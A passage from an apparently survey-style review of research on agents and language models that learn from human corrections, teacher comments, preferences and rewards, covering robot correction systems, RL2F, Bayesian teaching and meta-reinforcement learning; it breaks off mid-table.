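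So the agent needed to remember the corrections but hardly needed a record of its own actions. This makes sense for corrections like "pick up the green triangle," which mean the same thing whatever happened in the last attempt. The program that generates them has already compared the attempt with the goal, so the agent doesn't have to. Many of these corrections are in effect further instructions, given one at a time.

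The agent could also follow corrections too narrowly. In one failed episode, it fetched a green ball from the correct room. The next correction was to go to the green goal, and on its next attempt the agent left the ball behind.

"Move a little left" is different because the right place to move to depends on where the block ended up last time. The block-pushing agent may well have learned to use its past attempts in this way, but the researchers removed past attempts only in the rooms experiment. The other types of correction in block pushing name landmarks, which the agent can find without its past attempts. The rise from 0.65 to 0.90 therefore doesn't show how much the agent used past attempts to interpret corrections. A more direct test would give it the same correction after two different attempts and check whether its next attempts differ in the right way.

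### Coaches and joysticks

The agents in the rooms learned the meaning of corrections indirectly, by imitating experts who already knew the goal. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021), Watkins, Darrell and colleagues had their agent learn to interpret advice in a separate stage. The agent first practices on simple tasks and earns reward for following a coach's advice. The coach then guides it through new tasks, and another network learns to imitate the successful runs without seeing the advice. This final agent works without the coach, using what it learned from the coached runs, which is stored in its weights.

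Some kinds of advice were hard to learn through reward. A simulated four-legged robot barely improved when the coach gave it the map coordinates of a point on its route, but it learned to follow coordinates relative to its own position. The coach could then use relative coordinates to steer the robot through mazes, and recordings of those runs served as training examples for following map coordinates. Watkins and colleagues used the same method to teach agents in a grid world to follow subgoals given in words, starting from advice about single actions.

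In the largest of four mazes for a simpler simulated robot, the final agent succeeded 45% of the time after coaching with relative coordinates. With the same number of units of supervision, it succeeded 28% of the time after training with demonstrations and 8% after reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the supervision used for grounding. When that supervision is included, the best kind of advice was still about eight times as efficient as demonstrations across the four mazes.

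However, a unit was one piece of advice or one demonstrated step, and a person may be able to demonstrate many steps in the time it takes to think of one piece of advice. When people spent 30 minutes either coaching an agent in the grid world or giving it demonstrations, coaching did slightly worse on average, although there were only three runs of each. People could not give demonstrations to the four-legged robot, so coaching has a clearer advantage there.

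Watkins and colleagues also found that grounding can fail when advice coincides with something else in the scene. If the coach says "open the door" only when a door is in front of the agent, the agent can learn to react to the door and ignore the words.

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues brought corrections to a physical arm in *No, to the Right* (2023), by dividing control between the robot and a person with a joystick. A joystick has two axes, while the robot's hand can move and turn in six ways. In their system, LILAC, language determines what the axes do:

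$$a=B(s,\ell)\,z$$

The vector $z$ holds the two joystick values, and $a$ holds the six components of the hand's movement. A network computes the matrix $B$ from the state $s$ and the latest utterance $\ell$. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf," pushing the joystick down moves the hand toward the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit," and the joystick then controls the tilt. The correction takes effect during the attempt, which matters when a robot cannot start over, for example after knocking over a cup.

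LILAC needed only 50 full demonstrations and less than two hours of recorded corrections for training. One reason is that a language model, GPT-3, sorts utterances by whether their meaning depends on the surroundings. The meaning of "tilt down" does not, so the network ignores the positions of objects when it computes the movement, and one recorded example can apply however the objects are arranged. For "toward the blue marker", the network still uses the marker's position.

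In a study with 12 students, LILAC did better than both a fully autonomous robot and shared control without corrections at grasping objects, moving them and completing tasks. But it used only the most recent utterance, so it could not interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that." The agent in the rooms had done worse without earlier corrections, but here the person at the joystick could remember the goal and what had already happened. Some participants did most of the work themselves, moving the robot's hand along one axis at a time. The study is therefore good evidence that corrections help people control a robot, but weaker evidence that the robot can work out what they want.

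### Learning from past teaching sessions

To train a model on people's own corrections, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, recorded 35 users who were neither engineers nor researchers as they taught simulated robots. A user typed an instruction, and a language model, PaLM 2-S, wrote a short program that defined a reward for the robot. A motion planner then found movements that scored well. The user watched the robot and typed a comment, and the model rewrote the program. A session ended when the user declared success or had given seven rounds of feedback. The 78 tasks covered five kinds of robot and ranged from stacking objects to making a robot dog trot.

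To help the model adapt in context, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it on 299 successful sessions. The first, LMPC-Skip, learned to write the final, correct program immediately. The second, LMPC-Rollouts, learned to predict the rest of the session, including the user's next comments. To respond, LMPC-Rollouts generates eight possible continuations of the session, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and sends the first program from it.

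The researchers kept 27 tasks out of training. On these, the versions compare as follows:

| Model | Success with the first program | Success after feedback | Share of first failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Original model with similar past sessions in its input | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

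The last column shows the share of sessions that succeeded after feedback, among those that did not succeed with the first program. It is the best measure of how well a model uses corrections, because it excludes sessions that succeeded before any were given. LMPC-Rollouts succeeded in nearly half of these sessions, compared with about a quarter for the original model. The comparison is a little unfair to LMPC-Skip, which had already solved more of the easier tasks and did not use search.

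LMPC-Rollouts raised overall success from 39.4% to 66.3%. The average length of a successful session fell from 2.4 turns to 1.9, counting the initial instruction as a turn. Better first programs account for part of this fall, so it does not measure the use of corrections alone. Success also rose on robots absent from the training data, by 31.5 percentage points with LMPC-Rollouts and 18.6 with LMPC-Skip. In a small test with two physical robots, success rose from 54% to 75%, but successful sessions took 2.9 turns with both models.

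The robot's performance also depended on who taught it. Liang and colleagues labeled sessions from the ten most successful users as "top-user" during training, then gave the model the same label at test time. Without this label, LMPC-Rollouts' success rate on the unfamiliar tasks was 10.5 percentage points lower. Training only on the ten users' sessions lowered it more, by 21.7 points, so the variety in the other users' sessions also helped. A second round of training, on sessions with the improved models, brought no further gain.

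### General-purpose models as interpreters

Since 2025, researchers have relied more on models pretrained on text and images. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) use one vision-language model to interpret what the user says and a second model to carry out short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce." The first model runs every second, or immediately if the user speaks. It also processes the camera images, so it can interpret remarks such as "that's not trash." *Yell At Your Robot* divided the work similarly, but could handle only the kinds of correction that people had written for its training data.

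*Hi Robot* gets around this by working backward from recordings of robots. The researchers cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and label each one. Another model then generates something a person might have said just before, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for a robot picking up a KitKat. The first model trains on these generated remarks, and it followed users' wishes better than a general-purpose model without this training. The method takes much less work than collecting real corrections, but the training data cover what people might say better than what a robot has to do after a mistake. The recordings contain no deliberate errors, whereas the agent in the rooms practiced on its own.

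A general model can also act on corrections without any robot training. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ARCHITECT on a physical arm. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program from ready-made functions for finding, grasping and moving objects. If the program fails, a person comments, for instance "grasp the cup from the top." The model then rewrites the program using the comment and a log of the failed run. The log helps it relate the comment to what the robot did and find the faulty step.

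After up to five corrections per task from an expert, the final programs succeeded in an average of 81% of runs across eight tasks. With corrections from a vision-language model, they succeeded in 38%. The programs did equally well with either source on the two simplest tasks, but when picking bread out of a cluttered box, they succeeded in 70% of runs with human corrections and in none with the model's. Chen and colleagues give the example of a gripper that releases an object too high above a surface because of a depth sensor error. A person sees the gap immediately, while a model has trouble detecting it from camera images.

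ARCHITECT also turns each correction into a short written rule and includes all the rules in the model's input for later tasks. In a study with six participants, people gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial without saved rules and 0.83 with rules from their own previous task. When nobody corrected the robot on the second task, it succeeded for four of the six participants with the saved rules and for none without them. Those four included all three participants who had given at least two corrections on the first task, but only one of the three who had given a single correction. If the robot happens to get a step right the first time, nobody corrects it, so it has no rule to use when the same step later fails.

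### Corrections about what matters and how much

Some corrections concern what the robot should take into account. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a correction to add a feature to the robot's description of the task, broaden an existing feature, or make the robot ignore an irrelevant one. If a robot has no hypothesis about a cup's distance from the table, a one-sentence correction could add that feature. But FLEX doesn't use information about degree. From "Stay even further away from the laptop," it can learn that distance from the laptop matters, but not that the current distance is too small.

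*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) covers only corrections of degree and timing. The system turns a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a small addition to the arm's commands during that second. The robot's own model stays unchanged and still produces the rest of the commands. After the researchers moved the base of a physical arm, it picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials in each of two setups. One correction for each failing set of ten trials raised this to 30 of 30. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned the task after at most one step.

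Such a correction can't specify which bowl to pick up. Kwon and colleagues classified the failures of two robot models on unfamiliar instructions. In only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions, the robot had the right target and plan but moved the wrong amount. In about half, it misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. Even suitable corrections can do harm when the system repeats them automatically. On a task with a microwave, one correction made five of nine failed runs succeed but made eight of 41 successful runs fail.

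The researchers wrote these corrections themselves. When GPT-5 mini was given the same videos and wrote corrections in the same format, it rescued no runs in up to ten attempts. *RoboThink* had more success with feedback from a model, in simulations where an unknown drift pushed the robot's hand off course. Its reasoning model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives feedback such as "push right, slightly." The model receives a table of the robot's commanded and actual movements, so it does not have to estimate distances from images alone.

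The robot's controller had to learn how to use this feedback. When the researchers added it to an untrained controller's prompt, success under a random drift fell from 42% to 16%. They then trained the controller with a version of DAgger, as Co-Reyes and colleagues had done, but without an expert. The training target was the controller's own planned movement minus the drift the reasoning model had estimated. In half of the training examples, they substituted feedback about a different drift and changed the target to match. The same scene then appeared with different feedback and a different correct movement, so the controller had to use the feedback to choose between them. This guards against the problem Watkins and colleagues had with the door.

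After this training, the success rate under the random drift was 84%, although each drift stayed the same throughout an episode. When the user wants a different object, the reasoning model rewrites the instruction instead.

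## Training language models to learn from a teacher's comments

Language models already understand most of the words in a correction, so they need less grounding than a small robot controller. They can still misunderstand what the user wants. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a user reads a long explanation and replies "be concise." One leading model rewrote the explanation in a few sentences, while another replied that it would be concise from then on and left the explanation unchanged.

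Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 try to train this ability directly. Klissarov and colleagues call their method RL2F, for reinforcement learning with language feedback. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) call theirs social meta-learning, a term from research on how children learn to learn from other people. The papers are not independent evidence, because their methods are nearly the same and all five authors of the second also worked on the first.

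### A teacher that knows the answer

Both methods start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition math or coding tasks with tests. A student model tries to solve a problem, and if it fails, a teacher model comments on the attempt. The teacher also sees the correct solution or the test results, and is prompted to guide the student without revealing the answer. The student tries again after each comment until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it needs more information about the problem but no greater skill.

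Formally, this is a partially observable decision process, in which an agent acts step by step but sees only part of the state. At turn $t$, the state is $s_t=(c_t,k_t)$, where $c_t$ is the conversation so far and $k_t$ is what only the teacher knows. The student writes a message $a_t$, the teacher replies with a comment $u_{t+1}$, and the conversation grows by both:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad u_{t+1}\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_t,a_t,k_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=(c_t,a_t,u_{t+1})$$

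The whole conversation earns a single reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the student gives a correct answer within } N \text{ turns}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The conversation is the inner loop of meta-training. In the outer loop, Cook and colleagues run eight conversations about the same problem and compare each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

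Training then makes the student's messages more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight conversations succeed, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. This algorithm, GRPO, is commonly used to train language models. Cook and colleagues also discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so earlier successes receive a larger reward.

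The reward depends only on the student's answers, so the student gains nothing by merely agreeing with the teacher. But the teacher knows the solution and is usually right, which gives the student little practice at rejecting bad advice. (Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could encourage sycophancy, and Tayal and colleagues note that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones.)

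If the teacher gave away the answers, the student could learn just to copy them. To check for this, Klissarov and colleagues searched the comments for the solution and also had a language model judge them. These checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. However, they looked for the solution itself, and a comment can contain much of the work without revealing the solution. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher tells the student which term of an equation to cancel and where that term comes from.

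### What the trained models gained

Before any training, Klissarov and colleagues gave comments to three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on four sets of hard problems. All four models left many problems unsolved after several turns. GPT-5 generally improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a set of applied math problems where the two started at about the same level. These are 2025 models, and later ones may use comments better without special training.

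The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems with a teacher. With comments, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the applied math problems. They also tested it with a teacher on three kinds of task outside math, and compared it with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer:

| Task, with a teacher's comments | Original model | Single-answer training | RL2F |
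|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

More math training alone did not help, so the gain must come from practice with conversations. The linguistic puzzles account for two thirds of the gain.

RL2F also raised the average score across ten tasks without a teacher, such as mazes, poker and Wordle, where the model sees the results of its own moves. The paper gives an average of 51.7 for RL2F, compared with 46.9 for the original model and 46.5 after single-answer training. (The ten scores it lists average 53.5 for RL2F and 48.8 for the original model, but the gap is about the same.) Most of the improvement came from mazes, which rose from 75 to 87.5, and a puzzle about sorting words into groups, which rose from 53 to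 72. RL2F did slightly worse than the original model on code editing and a word-chaining game.

Klissarov and colleagues think that the training made the model more willing to change its answer. On one problem about a differential equation, the original model assumed that the solution shrinks toward zero. The teacher said this assumption was the likely mistake. The model defended and repeated its answer, then repeated it again after a second comment, this time without any visible reasoning. The RL2F model began with the same wrong answer but reached the correct one on its third attempt. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second comment to the original model suggested adding a term to a solution whose form was entirely wrong. The paper's other examples show similar repetition, but not how common it is. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes training against a related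 tendency, using the model's single-turn answers as an anchor.

Two results suggest that these models improve partly by understanding the comments, and not only because they stop repeating themselves and so have more chances to be right. Cook and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer after each comment. This probability rose over the conversation in a model that had learned from successful conversations, but showed no clear trend in the original model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, ran a more direct control with a related method. When they replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, the models solved fewer problems over two turns.

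Cook and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a relatively small model from 2025, and trained it on 2,000 competition math problems. The training conversations had at most four turns, but in tests the model kept improving for up to ten turns. A model trained on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem, did about equally well on the first turn but fell behind on later ones. Practice with comments on math also helped the model use comments on code, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more useful comments at test time, but made much less difference in training. So a student can apparently learn to use advice by practicing with a teacher no more capable than itself.

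### When the problem arrives in pieces

In these training problems, the student has the full question from the start, but people often leave things out and add them later. For example, someone might ask how much paint a room needs, then mention the size of the walls, and later say that they want two coats. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) introduced a benchmark for such conversations, Lost-in-Conversation. It splits ordinary test problems into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one per turn. On average, 15 models scored 90% when given the whole problem at once and 65% when given it in pieces.

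In Cook and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B also solved fewer math problems when they came in pieces (62.7%) than when it saw them whole (92.0%). Social meta-learning raised its score on the problems in pieces to 69.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap, although the model had never trained on incomplete problems. Single-answer training raised that score only to 63.7%.

Asking for the missing information would be better than guessing, but the student discovered this only slowly by itself. Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage called Q-priming before reinforcement learning. They generated conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, with probability

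$$P(t)=0.75^t$$

at turn $t$, so that most questions came early. To make the questions useful, they showed the student its previous attempt and the teacher's private information, and asked it to write an informative question. The model then learned to imitate these conversations without the private information. After reinforcement learning, it was over five times more likely than the original model to ask a clarifying question on the benchmark, and it made far fewer premature attempts. One possible weakness is that a model that knows the answer can ask about exactly the right detail, while a model that doesn't may have no way to tell which detail matters. The reinforcement learning stage gives it a chance to find out which questions work in practice.

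Training aimed at the benchmark can close much more of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) build on the fact that the same model does well when it gets all the pieces in one list. They first train the model to wait or ask while information is missing. Then they have it answer from the full list, and train it to give that answer similar probabilities when the same pieces arrive one by one. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on math problems given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage alone and to 71.7% after both, about the same as the original model's 71.5% with the full list. Across five models, the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost accuracy, while telling the models to wait helped little or made things worse. The models therefore seem to lose much of their accuracy by answering too soon and then building on the guess.

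The simulated user in these experiments is unusually easy to work with, because everything it says is true and explicit, and its goal never changes. In a small test, Chen and colleagues had the user give some wrong values and correct them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B remained similarly accurate. Cook and colleagues also assume a fixed goal, and leave users who change their minds to future work.

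### Comments that improve the first attempt

Researchers can also use a teacher's comments to train a model to need fewer of them. Song and colleagues assume that comments are available in training but not afterwards, and measure only the model's first attempt. Rewarding the model for success over two turns does not reliably improve that attempt. On Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of problems on its first attempt after this training, compared with 37% after training on single answers. The two methods also had similar scores on math and shortest-path problems, but on one type of matrix puzzle the model scored 95% after two-turn training and 13% after single-answer training.

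Their first solution, self-distillation, treats the improved second answer as if the model had given it immediately. If $x_0$ is the problem, $x_1$ is the problem followed by the first attempt and the comment, and $y_1$ is the second answer, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\Big[\big(R(x_0,y_1)-b_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\Big].$$

The model writes its second attempt, $y_1$, after seeing the comment, but training changes the probability of $y_1$ without the comment. Training compares the reward for $y_1$ with a baseline $b_0$, the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts succeed and the comments make every second attempt succeed. Each second attempt then scores $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If training compared the second attempts with each other instead, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing.

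The second method trains the model to predict the comments. The two methods raised first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves to 80% and 88%. On a standard set of math problems, the gains were much smaller, from 53% with single-answer training to 55% and 57%.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried the second idea. They trained the student on the teacher's turns as well as its own but withheld the teacher's private information, so the student had to learn to find the error from the attempt alone. The model could then act as both student and teacher at test time, and it did better with its own criticism than with comments from a teacher that had the solution.

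GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several attempts at a problem, so it learns nothing when all of them fail and get the same reward. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses comments only in this case. GPT-4o summarizes what went wrong, and the model makes eight new attempts with the summary in its input. If only some succeed, ordinary GRPO applies. If all succeed, a separate training objective contrasts them with the earlier failures.

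Qwen3-4B averaged 50.3% on eight math and science benchmarks before training, 61.2% after GRPO and 68.4% after MulFeRL, all without comments at test time. In the same comparison, Song and colleagues' prediction method reached 62.8%, and on an older Qwen model it did no better than GRPO. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues also tested the trained models with comments. MulFeRL stayed ahead at every turn, but it had started ahead, so its lead is weak evidence that it used the comments better.

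Methods like these store what they learn in the model's weights. If the goal varies between users, the trained model cannot get the first attempt right for all of them, just as an agent with a fixed habit could not in the grid with lemons and plums.

### How much this shows about goals

A math problem states its goal in full, so even a very helpful comment adds no information about the goal and only helps with the reasoning. This is also why a model can usefully comment on its own solutions to such problems. Its own comments cannot tell it whether a traveler cares more about the price or the arrival time, because nothing it has seen determines the answer.

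Problems that arrive in pieces are closer to learning a goal, because some details, such as the number of coats of paint, are up to the user and the model cannot work them out. But once the user has said "two coats," the model only has to include that number and never has to infer what the user wants from indirect evidence.

Two of the ten tasks that Klissarov and colleagues ran without a teacher involve a user's preferences, and they show little transfer. RL2F raised the score for eliciting preferences from 29.3 to 32.5 and for recommending movies from 69.3 to 69.6. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, but a difference of 0.3 is negligible in any case. The 3.2-point gain in eliciting preferences may be real, but it is much smaller than the 19-point gain in sorting words.

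### Training on preferences the user leaves unstated

Other researchers make the user's wishes the hidden part of the task. *AcCoRD* (2026), an evaluation of how agents work with users, separates a goal such as buying running shoes from preferences such as a price under $80 and the color white. An agent that buys running shoes can still disappoint the user if the shoes cost too much or are the wrong color.

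The clearest results come from a task about flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight $\theta_k$ for each of these four features, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and picks the flight $o$ with the highest total

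$$U(o,\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}o_k\,\theta_k.$$

There are 624 possible users, so the model starts with $\log_2 624\approx 9.3$ bits of uncertainty. Each choice among three flights provides at most $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits, so five rounds provide at most 7.9 bits. Even an ideal reasoner therefore cannot always identify the user, though it may know enough to recommend the right flight.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of training models on this task. One used conversations in which the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. The other used conversations with an ideal Bayesian assistant, which starts with all users equally likely and updates after each choice. Its early recommendations are often wrong. The researchers tested each model on new sets of flights:

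| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on the user's true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The original model learned almost nothing from the user's choices, and neither prompts to reason step by step nor 30 rounds of interaction helped much. After either kind of training, it improved from round to round. (The human participants saw only 48 of the users, so their figures are not strictly comparable.)

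The Bayesian assistant's guesses make better training data than the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. In the first rounds, the model cannot work out from the conversation which flight is right, so training on the true choice rewards it for details that happen to fit. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so the model can learn to reproduce it. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products, where an exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to build.

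*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined what these trained models represent internally. The version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. When the first version disagreed with the ideal assistant, it tended to favor the assistant's second choice over its third more strongly than the other version did.

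The researchers then used simple linear models to read an estimate of the user's preferences from each network's internal activity. Both versions contained such an estimate, and the Bayesian-trained model's was better. They also calculated which flight each estimate would favor. The Bayesian-trained model recommended about as well as its estimate allowed, but the other model's recommendations did not use all the information in its estimate. Copying the better estimate into that model improved its recommendations, though not to the level of the Bayesian-trained one. So an agent that ignores a preference may have failed to infer it, or may have inferred it without acting on it. Both studies trained only small models from 2024. Larger models already did better in the original tests, where Llama 3 70B rose from 45% to 58% without any special training.

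Unlike the flight assistant, which can only wait for the user's next choice, an agent in an open conversation can also ask questions. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards an agent for improving its prediction of what type of user it is talking to. In simulated lessons, the agent learned to ask about the student's type in its first turn. An agent without this reward identified the type better than chance, mainly because students sometimes stated their preferences without being asked.

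Too many questions can annoy the user, so the reward has to balance what the agent learns by asking against that annoyance. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated users with different preferences and rewards the agent both for completing the task and for interacting well. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system in which the training program also makes precise requests vague. The agent learned to ask for clarification only when it needed to.

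Imitation seems to work less well here than it did for flights. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) found that responses matched the user's preferences 22% better with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. The paper suggests this is because people's remarks often reveal a preference only indirectly, and many turns reveal nothing new. The Bayesian assistant avoided this difficulty because it could calculate exactly how much each choice revealed.

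*PB-GRPO* (October 2026) uses even more indirect signals. For up to eight rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 plays a user with a fixed personality and a hidden preference, which the agent has to infer from the user's tone, choice of topics and reactions. But an agent trained this way learns how one language model hints at a preference when told to, and real people may give different hints or none. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* cites some evidence that the skills carry over, from earlier work in which training with simulated users improved collaboration with real people.

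## Scores, success labels and preferences as inputs to the agent

An agent that receives only scores has to try different things and compare the results, because a score of two out of five doesn't show what to change, as a comment such as "be concise" does. The same is true of an agent that receives only success labels or preferences.

### Networks that observe their own reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes to the training algorithm and the agent itself never observes it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, also gave it to the agent. Both used recurrent networks, which have a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and that serves as its memory:

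$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's current observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its previous action and the reward for it. After training, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the hidden state $h_t$ changes. The hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next and resets when a new episode begins.

The outer loop increases the total reward over the episode, so an early action that yields little reward can be worthwhile if it reveals something that helps the agent get more reward later.

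One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows this clearly. It is a bandit task with eleven options, and an episode lasts five choices. One of the first ten options is the target and pays 5 points, while the other nine pay 1 point each. The eleventh option pays a tenth of the target's number. The target changes between episodes, but these rules do not. Suppose the target is option 7:

1. The hidden state contains nothing about this episode yet. The network chooses option 11 and earns 0.7.
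2. The network receives "option 11" and "0.7" as inputs, which change its hidden state. It now chooses option 7 and earns 5.
3. The network receives "option 7" and "5," and chooses option 7 again for the rest of the episode.

The total is 20.7 points. An agent that ignored option 11 and tried the others one by one until it found the target would earn 11 points on average. Its first choice would earn an expected 1.4 points, compared with 0.55 for option 11, but it would usually spend much of the episode searching.

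The 0.7 is the lowest reward in this episode but the most useful. The trained network responds to each reward in whatever way earned the most in total over its training episodes, whereas an agent with a built-in rule to repeat high-reward choices would avoid option 11. Two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, could not use the 0.7 as a hint because they do not account for the connection between the options.

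Most bandit tasks have no such hint, and their rewards are random. In Duan and colleagues' version, each option pays 1 point with its own unknown probability and otherwise nothing. Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal under slightly different conditions, and with a greedy method that always picks the option with the best average so far:

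| Task | Random choice | Greedy | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 options, 10 choices | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 options, 100 choices | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 options, 500 choices | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only ten choices, there is little time to benefit from exploration, so the greedy method does as well as the Gittins index. In longer episodes, the greedy method does worse because it stops exploring too early. The trained network explores enough to match the Gittins index in the second task but not in the third. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the network was capable of a better strategy than the one it learned through reinforcement learning.

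### From payoffs to goals

Two other experiments come closer to learning what someone wants. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic study of monkeys, in which food is always under the same one of two objects. In each round, their network chose between two unfamiliar images, earning +1 for one and −1 for the other. The images switched sides at random, but the correct one stayed the same for the episode. The trained network had to guess in the first round and chose correctly from the second round on, whichever image it had picked first. A single score was enough because the network had learned in training that exactly one image is correct. However, even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

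Duan and colleagues placed their agent in mazes with a hidden target that stayed in the same place for two attempts. Successful paths averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. The agent usually remembered the target, but sometimes it forgot and searched again, and in about 8% of the mazes its second path was longer than its first.

What such a network has learned about scores can mislead it on other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of options whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result from one option was evidence in favor of the other. These networks did well on other tasks of that kind, but when the two options were independent, they did worse than a network trained on independent options. A robot could make the same mistake with a person's scores. If every training task had exactly two possible goals, a low score for one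 would always point to the other, and the robot might still infer the other goal when the person wants something else.

### One demonstration, one attempt, one label

A person is unlikely to score hundreds of actions, and human praise does not follow the fixed rules of a programmed reward. In *Watch, Try, Learn*, Zhou, Jang and colleagues (2019) reduced the feedback to one success-or-failure label, which the agent receives after watching one demonstration and making one attempt.

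Their simulated gripper presses buttons, grasps objects, pushes them together, and moves them to the edge of a table. Demonstrations of these tasks can be ambiguous. For example, if a person presses the left button, which is red, the task could be to press the left button or to press the red one. The two buttons swap places before the robot's turn, so it has to choose between the left button and the red one. The demonstration in the grid with 32 possible goals was ambiguous in the same way.

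Two policies handle the two attempts. The first receives the demonstration $d$. The second receives the demonstration, the first attempt $\tau$ and its label $y$. Both learn by imitation, from training tasks for which a person has recorded at least two demonstrations. One serves as $d$, and the other provides the states $s_t$ and correct actions $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{I}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi^{\mathrm{I}}_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,d)\big]$$

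$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{II}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi^{\mathrm{II}}_\phi(a_t\mid s_t,d,\tau,y)\big]$$

The label is an input to the second policy, and neither loss rewards the agent for success. The policy learns to use the label because it helps predict what the person does in the other demonstration. Suppose the robot presses the left button, which is now blue, and the label is "failure." In training tasks like this one, the person presses the red button in the other demonstration, so the policy can lower its loss by learning to switch buttons after a failure. If the label is "success," the person presses the left button again.

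Zhou and colleagues train the two policies separately because the second one learns from the first one's attempts. If a single network did both jobs, every update meant to improve its second attempts would also change its first attempts, and the recorded first attempts would no longer match its behavior. Earlier methods therefore collected new attempts after every update, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. Zhou and colleagues instead train the first policy, freeze it and collect its attempts once. For the version that works from camera images, 1,500 attempts were enough.

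They tested the agents on 40 tasks with objects that were absent from training. These are the results for agents that received the objects' positions directly:

| Method | Attempts on the new task before the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without seeing a demonstration of the new task | 0 | 9% |
| Imitation with one demonstration | 0 | 30% |
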